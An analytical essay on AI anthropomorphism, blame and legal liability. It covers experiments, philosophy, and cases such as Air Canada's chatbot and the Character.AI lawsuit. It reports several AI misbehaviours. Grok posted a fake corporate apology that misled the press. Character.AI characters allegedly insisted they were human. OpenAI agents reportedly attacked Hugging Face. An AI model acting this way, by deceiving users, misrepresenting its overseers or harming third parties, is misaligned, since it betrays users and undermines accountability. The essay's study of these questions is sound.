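Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording made everyone hold the company less responsible, but the company's average responsibility score was 2.78 points higher with that wording. This difference could easily be due to chance, since a confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher.

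#### What the main effect means

Petersen and Almor base their conclusion on a statistical model that also includes each person's experience with AI. A main effect usually means the average difference between two conditions across everyone. In a model with an interaction, the difference can vary with experience. In simplified form:

effect of agentive wording = b + d × experience

The number b, reported as the main effect, is the effect only for someone whose experience is coded as zero in the model. The interaction, d, is how much the effect changes as experience increases.

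Suppose, for example, that b is 6 and d is -4. Agentive wording then raises the company's rating by 6 points for someone with an experience score of 0 and by 2 points for a score of 1, but lowers it by 2 points for a score of 2 and by 6 points for a score of 3. The main effect is 6, even though the wording helps the company among people with scores of 2 or 3.

Petersen and Almor found that the wording reduced the company's responsibility more among people with more AI experience (interaction p = .015). Their claim that it did so at every level of experience is harder to accept, because the overall average should then have fallen too, unless the two groups differed considerably in experience.

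The signs of the published coefficients also cast doubt on blame transfer. In the models for both the AI and the company, the main effect of wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive. For the AI, Petersen and Almor interpret this to mean that agentive wording increased its responsibility among inexperienced people, with the opposite trend among experienced people. If they coded the two wordings the same way in both models, the company's responsibility followed the same pattern. Inexperienced people would then show blame addition and experienced people something closer to blame softening, so neither group would show blame transfer.

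Another experiment, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found no significant effect of wording. In its story, an adviser on a healthcare platform, described in either humanlike or mechanical terms, gave wrong medical advice that cost a user money. However, people who credited the adviser with deeper human qualities blamed the platform less. This correlation supports the transfer view, but it doesn't show that those beliefs reduced the blame, because the researchers varied only the description.

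#### Experience with AI

People's experience with AI may matter more than wording. The table divides Petersen and Almor's participants into four groups of about 30 by how much experience they said they had.

| Experience with AI | AI's responsibility | Company's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| Second quarter | 54.1 | 69.7 |
| Third quarter | 49.9 | 76.8 |
| Most | 33.8 | 65.9 |

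People with more experience held the AI less responsible (a correlation of -0.29) but did not hold the company more responsible (-0.03). The group that blamed the AI least also gave the company the lowest rating of the four groups. If blaming the AI usually reduced blame on the company, that group should have blamed the company most.

Petersen and Almor expected experience to reduce blame on the AI because people who understand a system have less need to explain its behaviour through human intentions. They describe a similar pattern in two studies by Kopp and colleagues. Factory workers thought a robot was more humanlike when the text called it Paul and described it as waiting patiently than when it was called UR-5 and described as being in idle mode, while technology students did not. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant link between how much people had used AI and how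 human their chatbot seemed, so using AI may not be enough to understand it in this way.

Few of Petersen and Almor's participants had much experience. Most were first- or second-year students, and the median rating of their own experience was 10 out of 100. The results may not apply to software engineers or to people who now use a chatbot every day.

### Autonomy

Calling a machine autonomous is enough to make people blame it more. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short stories about accidents in places such as factories and hospitals. In one, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving a metal rod when the rod impaled a car worker's shoulder. The two versions were otherwise identical, and neither described the machine making a choice.

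In the first experiment, with 145 people, the "autonomous robot" label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29 points on 7-point scales. In the second, with 143 people, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. People saw almost no capacity for feeling in either machine, so the extra blame did not depend on it. The effects are small, and the blame measure included whether the machine had caused the accident, which is not the same as blame. The label also changed two things at once, by describing the machine as autonomous and by calling it a "robot", a word that may by itself bring to mind a humanlike body.

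The third experiment avoids both problems. Its 282 participants read about a military robot that shot a girl during a raid. The robot was humanoid in every version, and the researchers varied only its abilities, such as how well it could recognise people and how much human oversight it had. They left out the question about causation. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
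|---|---|---|
| Robot's agency | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame on the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame on the commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame on the technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the more capable robot more, but did not blame the officer or the operator significantly less. In the first experiment, people blamed the safety manager about equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. The confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of 0.08 points to a rise of 0.15, which rules out a large shift of blame away from the manager. The result for the operator is less certain, because the data are also compatible with a fall of about half a point.

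If the transfer argument is right, people should put less blame on those responsible for a machine when the machine is more independent. Dawtry and Callan found little sign of this in their experiments, though they did not ask about the companies that built or deployed the machines. Similarly, Carro and Lagnado's participants did not blame a developer less when its AI had more agency.

### A face and autonomy in one experiment

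In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and colleagues (2024) varied a humanlike cue, the look of a car's front, separately from the car's autonomy. Their 262 participants read a news report about a car colliding with a cyclist. The picture showed a car with an ordinary front, an aggressive one with slanted headlights, or a "baby face" with large headlights and a small grille. The car was either partly automated, with a driver who had to be ready to take over, or fully autonomous. Participants rated the responsibility of the car, its occupant and its manufacturer from 1 to 7.

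The design of the car's face had no significant effect on how much responsibility people assigned to the manufacturer. Full autonomy increased the manufacturer's responsibility by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.83) and reduced the occupant's by about a point.

When the car was partly automated, a baby face lowered the responsibility assigned to the car itself by 0.75 points. When the car was fully autonomous, the baby face raised it by only about 0.20 points (-0.75 plus an interaction of +0.95).

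The second experiment by Messer and colleagues, with 146 people, does not support their argument that a cute, baby-faced design backfires on an autonomous car by attracting more blame than an ordinary design. The baby-faced autonomous car averaged 6.00 for responsibility, while autonomous cars of both designs together averaged 6.37, so the ordinary one must have scored above 6.37. Participants held the baby-faced car more responsible when it was fully autonomous than when it was partly automated, but still less responsible than the ordinary autonomous car.

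In a third experiment, with 258 people, a baby face made an autonomous car seem less capable, and people who thought a car less capable held it more responsible. This suggests that a car's face can affect blame by changing how capable the car seems. Dawtry and Callan found that machines with more agency received more blame. The two results are compatible because a machine can seem both independent and bad at its job, which gives people two reasons to blame it.

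In this research, the published averages for how autonomous the cars seemed go as high as 9.84 on what the text calls a 7-point scale, so the text must contain an error. Every car also had headlights and a grille that could look like a face, so the experiments compared different faces rather than a face with none.

### Effects by cue

Autonomy increases blame on the AI more consistently than humanlike presentation does. In Messer and colleagues' first experiment, autonomy also increased blame on the manufacturer. The evidence that humanlike cues reduce blame on a company comes mainly from studies of humanoid service robots. None of these experiments varied only the AI's name. An empty cell in the table means the study provides no result for that effect.

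| Cue | Study | Perceived mind | Blame on the AI | Blame on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech added to text | Cohn and colleagues | Rises | | |
| "I" instead of "The system" | Cohn and colleagues | No general effect | | |
| Name, informal tone and warmth together | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | More humanlike, but no more intelligent or conscious | | |
| Humanoid robot instead of a vending machine | Kahn and colleagues | | Higher | |
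| Robot instead of a computer | Kawai and colleagues | More agency | No clear difference | |
| More humanlike service agent | *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* | | | Falls |
| Display of guilt and sadness | Lee and colleagues | Rises | No reliable link with perceived mind | |
| Agentive wording | Petersen and Almor | | Rises among less experienced people | No fall on average; may fall among more experienced people |
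| Baby-faced car | Messer and colleagues | | Falls if partly automated; inconsistent if autonomous | No significant change |
| Full instead of partial automation | Messer and colleagues | | Rises in one experiment, no overall change in another | Rises |
| "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | Dawtry and Callan | More agency | Rises | |
| More capable military robot | Dawtry and Callan | More agency | Rises | |

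## Whether blaming the AI weakens accountability

In most of the experiments, people put at least some blame on the machine. Whether that weakens accountability depends on what happens to the people and companies behind the machine. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which someone is accountable when they have an enforceable obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a government agency, an oversight committee or the press. The forum can question them, judge them and possibly impose sanctions.

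Blaming the AI weakens accountability in this sense only if it leads a forum to question the people responsible less closely or treat them more leniently. Customers could be furious with Clara while a health regulator still makes the developer hand over its test results. Accountability can also fail when people blame the right company, if nobody can make that company answer for the harm.

### The computer as a scapegoat

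The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, described this danger in 1994 and 1996. Cooper and colleagues explain that she identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to tell who was at fault. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. Finally, people blame the computer itself.

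Nissenbaum argues that computers can become scapegoats because once people have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. This is especially likely when a computer takes over a job from someone who used to answer for mistakes. For example, a customer would have blamed a pharmacist for bad advice, but Clara now does the advising. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the injury but has no intentions.

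The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how hard it can be to find the humans at fault, and how much simpler it is to blame the computer. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, contributing to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and a bad interface among the causes. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them.

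People blamed computers long before chatbots became humanlike. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83 percent thought computers made decisions or had intentions. Only 21 percent, about six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for errors, but the students interviewed presumably knew more than most people about who writes software.

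### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum assumes that some human deserves the blame. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody does. In this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

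Machines that keep learning after they are sold do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but could not have predicted this delay. Because the lift has to learn by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these mistakes to be justly held responsible for them, and calls this the responsibility gap.

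Scapegoating is therefore a different problem from a true responsibility gap. If no human deserves the blame, blaming the lift does not let a guilty person escape. The greater danger to accountability is that people will mistake ordinary negligence for a gap, for instance by thinking that Clara made its own decision when the developer had skipped an obvious test.

Critics doubt that responsibility gaps are common. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) describe two objections. Johnson argues that gaps arise only if designers choose to let them. Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) add that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every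 cause, yet people in those industries still answer for their decisions.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession covers many cases, such as Clara's. Her developer may have been unable to predict one bad answer about a cold remedy, but it could predict that a language model would sometimes be wrong about medicines. Two decades after the paper, The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

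### Punishing a machine

A second worry is that an AI can take the blame without facing any consequences. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but the apparent wrongdoer is a machine that cannot deserve punishment.

In a 2021 survey, Lima and colleagues tested whether the public wants to punish machines. The 3,315 participants, all US residents, read about a harmful act committed by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. The text described the agent as either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how much punishment it deserved and how aware it was of its actions. They used four-point scales that, judging by the published averages, ran from 0 to 3.

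| Average rating | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish the machines about half as much as the scale allowed, although they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. On average, they did not expect punishment to deter a machine or to satisfy the desire for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay compensation. They thought machines could learn from their mistakes, but those who believed this most strongly did not want more punishment than others did. A second survey, of 244 people chosen to be demographically representative, produced similar results.

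Participants were deeply split over punishment, which the average rating does not show. The standard deviation is 1.28, which is very large for a scale this short. If each rating was a single whole number from 0 to 3, the average and standard deviation imply that about 70 percent of participants chose one of the two extremes. Between roughly 33 and 43 percent must have chosen the lowest rating, and between 27 and 37 percent the highest. "People want to punish AI" is therefore a poor summary, because many participants did not want to punish it at all.

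The survey also gives little reason to think that punishing the AI replaces punishing humans. Participants held the manufacturer and the other people and organisations involved responsible too, and thought they deserved punishment. When the machine was completely autonomous, participants held the supervisor less responsible but everyone else more responsible. Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether punishing the manufacturer reduces the desire to punish the machine. If it does, some of that desire may come from people who doubt that anyone else will be punished.

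People may hold back from blaming a machine when it causes serious harm. For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants blamed all three to a similar degree, but they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. This interpretation is encouraging, but the experiment measured judgments of the agent that took the risk, not of the humans behind the robot.

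### Blame as evidence of what failed

Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they object to dismissing all blame on AI as scapegoating. They argue that even misplaced blame shows that something violated people's expectations, and that investigators can use it to find out what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of blame.

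| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it suggests went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The designers did not make the system transparent enough or build in enough safeguards |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | An organisation relied too heavily on automation and left people too little authority |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The design, training or deployment allowed something that people find unacceptable |

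Suppose all three complaints follow Clara's mistake. Each is about the AI, but each leads to a decision that people made. The customer has no idea where the advice came from, so an investigator might ask the developer why Clara cites no source. A pharmacist says the system gave no opportunity to correct the reply, which raises a question about how the pharmacy chain set up the service. A newspaper reader thinks software should never advise on drug combinations, which is a question for both companies and for regulators.

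Killoran and Park propose the scheme based on earlier research, including Killoran's doctoral dissertation, but leave linking the three kinds of blame to legal outcomes to future researchers. One test would be to collect complaints about several AI failures, have people sort them without knowing what caused each failure, and compare the results with the findings of official investigations.

Complaints about an AI will probably improve accountability only partly, because people complain about what they think happened, which may be wrong. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If so, a patient who complained that the algorithm had overruled a doctor would direct investigators to the wrong problem.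 Not knowing how an AI works is also weak evidence of a fault, since most people don't know how most machines work, including ones that work perfectly well.

Humanlike design could make complaints less informative. A customer who thinks of an AI named Clara as a person may say that Clara was careless, while a customer of a plain text service would say that it gave no warning about blood-pressure tablets. The second complaint is much easier to act on. Someone also has to read the complaints and want to follow them up, but complaints often go first to the company with the most to lose from an investigation.

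### Whether an AI can be a fitting target of blame

Some philosophers go further and defend blaming the AI itself. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame achieves between people and whether blaming a machine could achieve the same things. They think blaming an AI cannot deliver retribution, because blame does not hurt it, but it could change the AI's behaviour if developers built systems that learned from blame.

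Other benefits of blame do not depend on the target. For example, people still condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Doing so protests what the slaveholders did, shows others what the speaker values, and helps people today think about right and wrong, even though it cannot reform the slaveholders. Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming a self-driving car can have the same benefits if the car puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety.

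They also count it as blame when people stop trusting someone who has let them down and change the relationship. With an AI, that could mean relying on it less or replacing it. This can cost a company money even if the user never thinks about the company, because a customer who gives up on Clara may take her prescriptions elsewhere.

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI might distract people from the real culprit. They say this risk is sometimes reason enough to blame only the designer or the company, but that in other cases no human is at fault. They also think an immediate response is sometimes worth the risk. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who objects immediately shows support for the customers made to wait, even if the restaurant's owner is away.

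The diner can still complain to the owner the next day, so blaming the robot need not replace blaming the restaurant. But the diner could have shown the same support by loudly calling the restaurant a disgrace. The argument shows that blaming an AI serves a purpose, but it gives less reason to blame the AI instead of the responsible company when that company is easy to name.

In a companion paper, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that an AI can deserve a certain kind of blame. If someone steps on your foot because another person pushed them, the act tells you nothing bad about them, but if they do it to hurt you, you can fairly call them cruel. On this view, people are blameworthy when their conduct expresses ill will or a lack of good will, and the conduct of some AI systems can express a lack of good will too. If training had led Clara to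 put pleasing callers ahead of their safety, its bad advice might be an example.

The argument for blaming an AI depends on whether its goals are enough like human desires, and Placani denies that current systems have desires. Even if the argument works, it does not move accountability to the machine. Altehenger and colleagues separate this kind of blameworthiness from deserving punishment and from owing anyone an explanation. Bovens's definition of accountability requires someone who can explain and justify their conduct and face sanctions, and Clara's developer would still have to do all three.

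### Who spoke and who was named

#### Stanford's vaccine algorithm

During the dispute over Stanford's COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, an official blamed software in front of the people it had harmed. A committee had created the algorithm, and the administration had realised by Tuesday, December 15, that something was wrong, according to SorryWatch's *why would we second guess the algorithm*. On Thursday night, the chief residents sent Stanford's leadership an angry letter (Michigan Public, 2020). At Friday's protest, Stanford director Tim Morrison told the residents, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

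A chief resident gave a more specific explanation, telling the residents that they had probably lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" for the algorithm to count, according to Newser's *Doctors Protest Vaccine Plan*. Both problems came from how people had designed the algorithm and what information they had given it.

But a Stanford spokesperson also accepted "complete responsibility" for the errors, in a statement to The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Algorithm Decided To Vaccinate Only Seven of Its Frontline COVID-19 Workers*. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported that by December 24, Stanford had adopted a new method that gave more weight to exposure to the virus. The leaders had to answer for the plan and change it, although these reports mention no sanctions.

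The case is a weak guide to humanlike AI, because the algorithm had no name, voice or personality. The residents were also unusually well placed to reject the excuse, because they worked for the hospital, knew who ran it and could protest in its corridors. A person harmed by a chatbot may not know which company built it.

#### Two apologies from Grok

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler. An apology appeared under Grok's name, while xAI said the posts came from a code update independent of the underlying model. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which AI companies deny responsibility for harmful output.

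An apology from Grok encourages readers to see Grok as the wrongdoer. But the stated cause was a code update, which a software company writes and releases, so the explanation points to xAI and, if anything, clears the model. People who read only the headline could easily have blamed a different party than those who read the explanation.

A second apology, in January 2026, did more obvious damage to accountability. Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of women and girls. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". Grok's account had also posted an apology that mentioned "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the problem. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, explains that a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology" and xAI had issued no such statement. Reuters initially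 treated the post as a response to the story, and other major outlets then reported that xAI was fixing its safeguards.

In Bovens's terms, a forum had asked xAI for an explanation, and xAI had not given one. Grok's imitation of a corporate apology then made it look as though xAI had. Readers could have blamed xAI entirely, and not Grok, and still have wrongly believed that the company had admitted the problem and started working on it. An experiment that measured only how readers divided the blame would have missed this harm.

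None of these accounts includes data on whether public pressure on the organisation fell. Stanford changed its plan within days, but it might have acted at least as fast if nobody had mentioned an algorithm. For Grok, researchers could compare how many complaints, news stories and cancelled subscriptions named xAI before and after each apology, although a drop could also occur because interest in most scandals fades. An experiment would give a clearer answer. Participants could read the same apology signed by either Grok or xAI, then say in their own words who should explain what happened and whether they would support an official investigation.

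## How the law treats the claim that the AI was at fault

Reporters could not make xAI explain itself, but a court can make a company answer questions and pay for harm. A company has almost no direct way to owe less by blaming its AI, because American, Canadian and EU law do not treat an AI system as a person that can be liable. If the public blames the AI, that could still indirectly reduce what the company pays, since ordinary people decide whether to sue, whom to sue and, on juries, how much fault each party bears.

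### Negligence, product liability and comparative fault

To prove negligence, Clara's customer would have to show that carelessness by the developer or the pharmacy chain caused her injury. It would not help the companies to argue that Clara was careless too, because Clara is software and software cannot owe anyone a duty.

Under product liability law in many places, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product. The injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. In design cases, American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which makes the test more like negligence.

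Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility among the parties, including the injured person. If the customer's losses are $100,000 and she is 10 percent at fault, she can recover $90,000. In many American states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. States also differ on whether a plaintiff can collect the full award from any one defendant or only that defendant's share.

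### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot should be held responsible for what it told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and asked for a partial refund. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

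Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The "separate legal entity" phrase is often quoted, but it is the tribunal's interpretation, not the airline's wording.

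Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

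The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of 670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An employee represented the airline, which failed to supply the contract terms it relied on. Sookman (2024) sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

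Even a better-argued defence would have faced a serious problem, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work. A chatbot that seems like a member of staff therefore gives a company no obvious way to avoid liability. If a human agent had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would probably have owed the same money. Making Clara more like a pharmacist would likewise make it more natural to ask who employs it.

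A humanlike manner could make a claim like Moffatt's easier to win. The customer must show that it was reasonable to rely on the information, and a company that gave its assistant a calm, expert voice might struggle to argue that it wasn't. The tribunal did not consider this point, and nothing in its decision suggests that Air Canada's chatbot had a name or a personality.

### The Character.AI lawsuit

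The chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* were far more humanlike. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and supposed therapists. He had become attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later supplied the company with computing services.

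The original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) opened by accusing AI developers of intentionally giving their systems "anthropomorphic qualities to obfuscate between fiction and reality". Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, describes the claim as one about a recklessly designed product marketed to children.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue, rejecting only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

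#### Speech and products

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output as speech. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words put together by a language model express anything. Conway also noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with its own rights under the Bill of Rights.

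Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool. On this reasoning, the distance between the companies and the AI's words weakened the companies' main defence, whereas critics of humanlike design fear that such distance will protect companies from blame.

The defendants also argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

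Humanlike features are hard to classify under this distinction. According to the complaint, the characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing. The ellipsis is part of the app's interface, but a stutter is also part of the text. If a higher court decided that the text was protected speech, a claim about the stutter might fail while a claim about age checks survived.

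#### Humanlike design as evidence against the company

Humanlike design also helped Garcia argue that the defendants could have foreseen the danger. She alleged that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text, because people expect words to come from someone who means them. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough for a duty of care, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. However, Conway found no authority for treating control over a chatbot like a hospital's custody of a patient, which can create a duty to prevent suicide.

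People's tendency to anthropomorphize therefore became a reason to expect more of the company. Under the path model, a developer that knows users will trust a character as they would a person has the foresight and obligation that justify blame.

Garcia also claimed that the defendants had deceived users. Many characters allegedly insisted they were real people, and the National Law Review describes a further allegation that voice calls would mislead younger users. Conway let this claim continue under Florida's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, finding that Garcia had properly alleged harm to Sewell from "anthropomorphic design decisions".

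No trial had yet tested the allegations, so none of this proves that the design caused Sewell's death. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free speech group FIRE, calls the analysis in Conway's speech ruling cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

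#### Settlement and bankruptcy

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Dawn, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts can follow or ignore.

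Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also had more than $50 million in debt and cited high development costs.

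By early December the company had chosen two winning bidders. A firm called Smirks and Pangs would take over the app for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid at $24.7 million. The sales still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8. The News International also reports that the company still faced private lawsuits and government investigations.

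The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. If the judge agrees, people with existing claims will generally have to seek payment from the sale money rather than from the new owner. They would compete with the company's other creditors, so some may receive less than they are owed.

Blaming the right company therefore doesn't guarantee payment. Google's presence in Garcia's lawsuit mattered because Google is much richer than Character Technologies. Conway kept Google in the case by allowing a claim that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product.

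### Laws that rule out blaming the AI

#### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 bars one version of the defence that the AI was at fault. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The governor signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

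Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The California Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it would allow, according to an analysis by the state's Legislature. The law would probably apply to Clara as follows.

| Argument by Clara's developer | Allowed? |
|---|---|
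| Clara acted on its own, so the developer is not liable | No |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen this error | Yes |
| The pharmacy chain turned off a safety check | Yes |
| The customer ignored a warning to ask a pharmacist | Yes |

The first two arguments can be hard to tell apart. A developer could describe Clara's unpredictable behavior and present it as evidence about foreseeability. Matthias's argument about the learning lift combines the two in much the same way. AB 316 might therefore change what lawyers say more than it changes the outcomes of cases.

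Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The customer still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the developer can still try to shift fault onto the customer. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

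#### Strict liability in Europe and New Jersey

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes fault largely irrelevant. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could matter in cases about companion chatbots. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

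When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to learn affects its safety. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias. The lift's manufacturer could not escape liability just by showing that the lift had learned dangerous behaviour on its own. However, no one could sue under the directive over a missed meeting.

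The victim does not lose compensation even if a third party contributed to the harm. If a defect in Clara and a mistake by the customer's clinic both caused the customer's injury, the developer would owe her the full amount and could then try to recover some of it from the clinic. Her own fault could reduce the award. A manufacturer may avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states can limit this defence.

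Clara's case might face a different difficulty, because the directive's introduction excludes information from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone*, a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Clara's developer could argue that advice about a cold remedy is also just information. The customer could reply that software which produces dangerous answers is itself defective. That argument resembles the distinction Conway drew in Florida between an app's design and the ideas within it.

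A New Jersey bill also proposes strict liability for chatbots. Under strict liability, an injured person generally doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a developer would gain less from arguing that it had tested its chatbot properly. The injured person would normally still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

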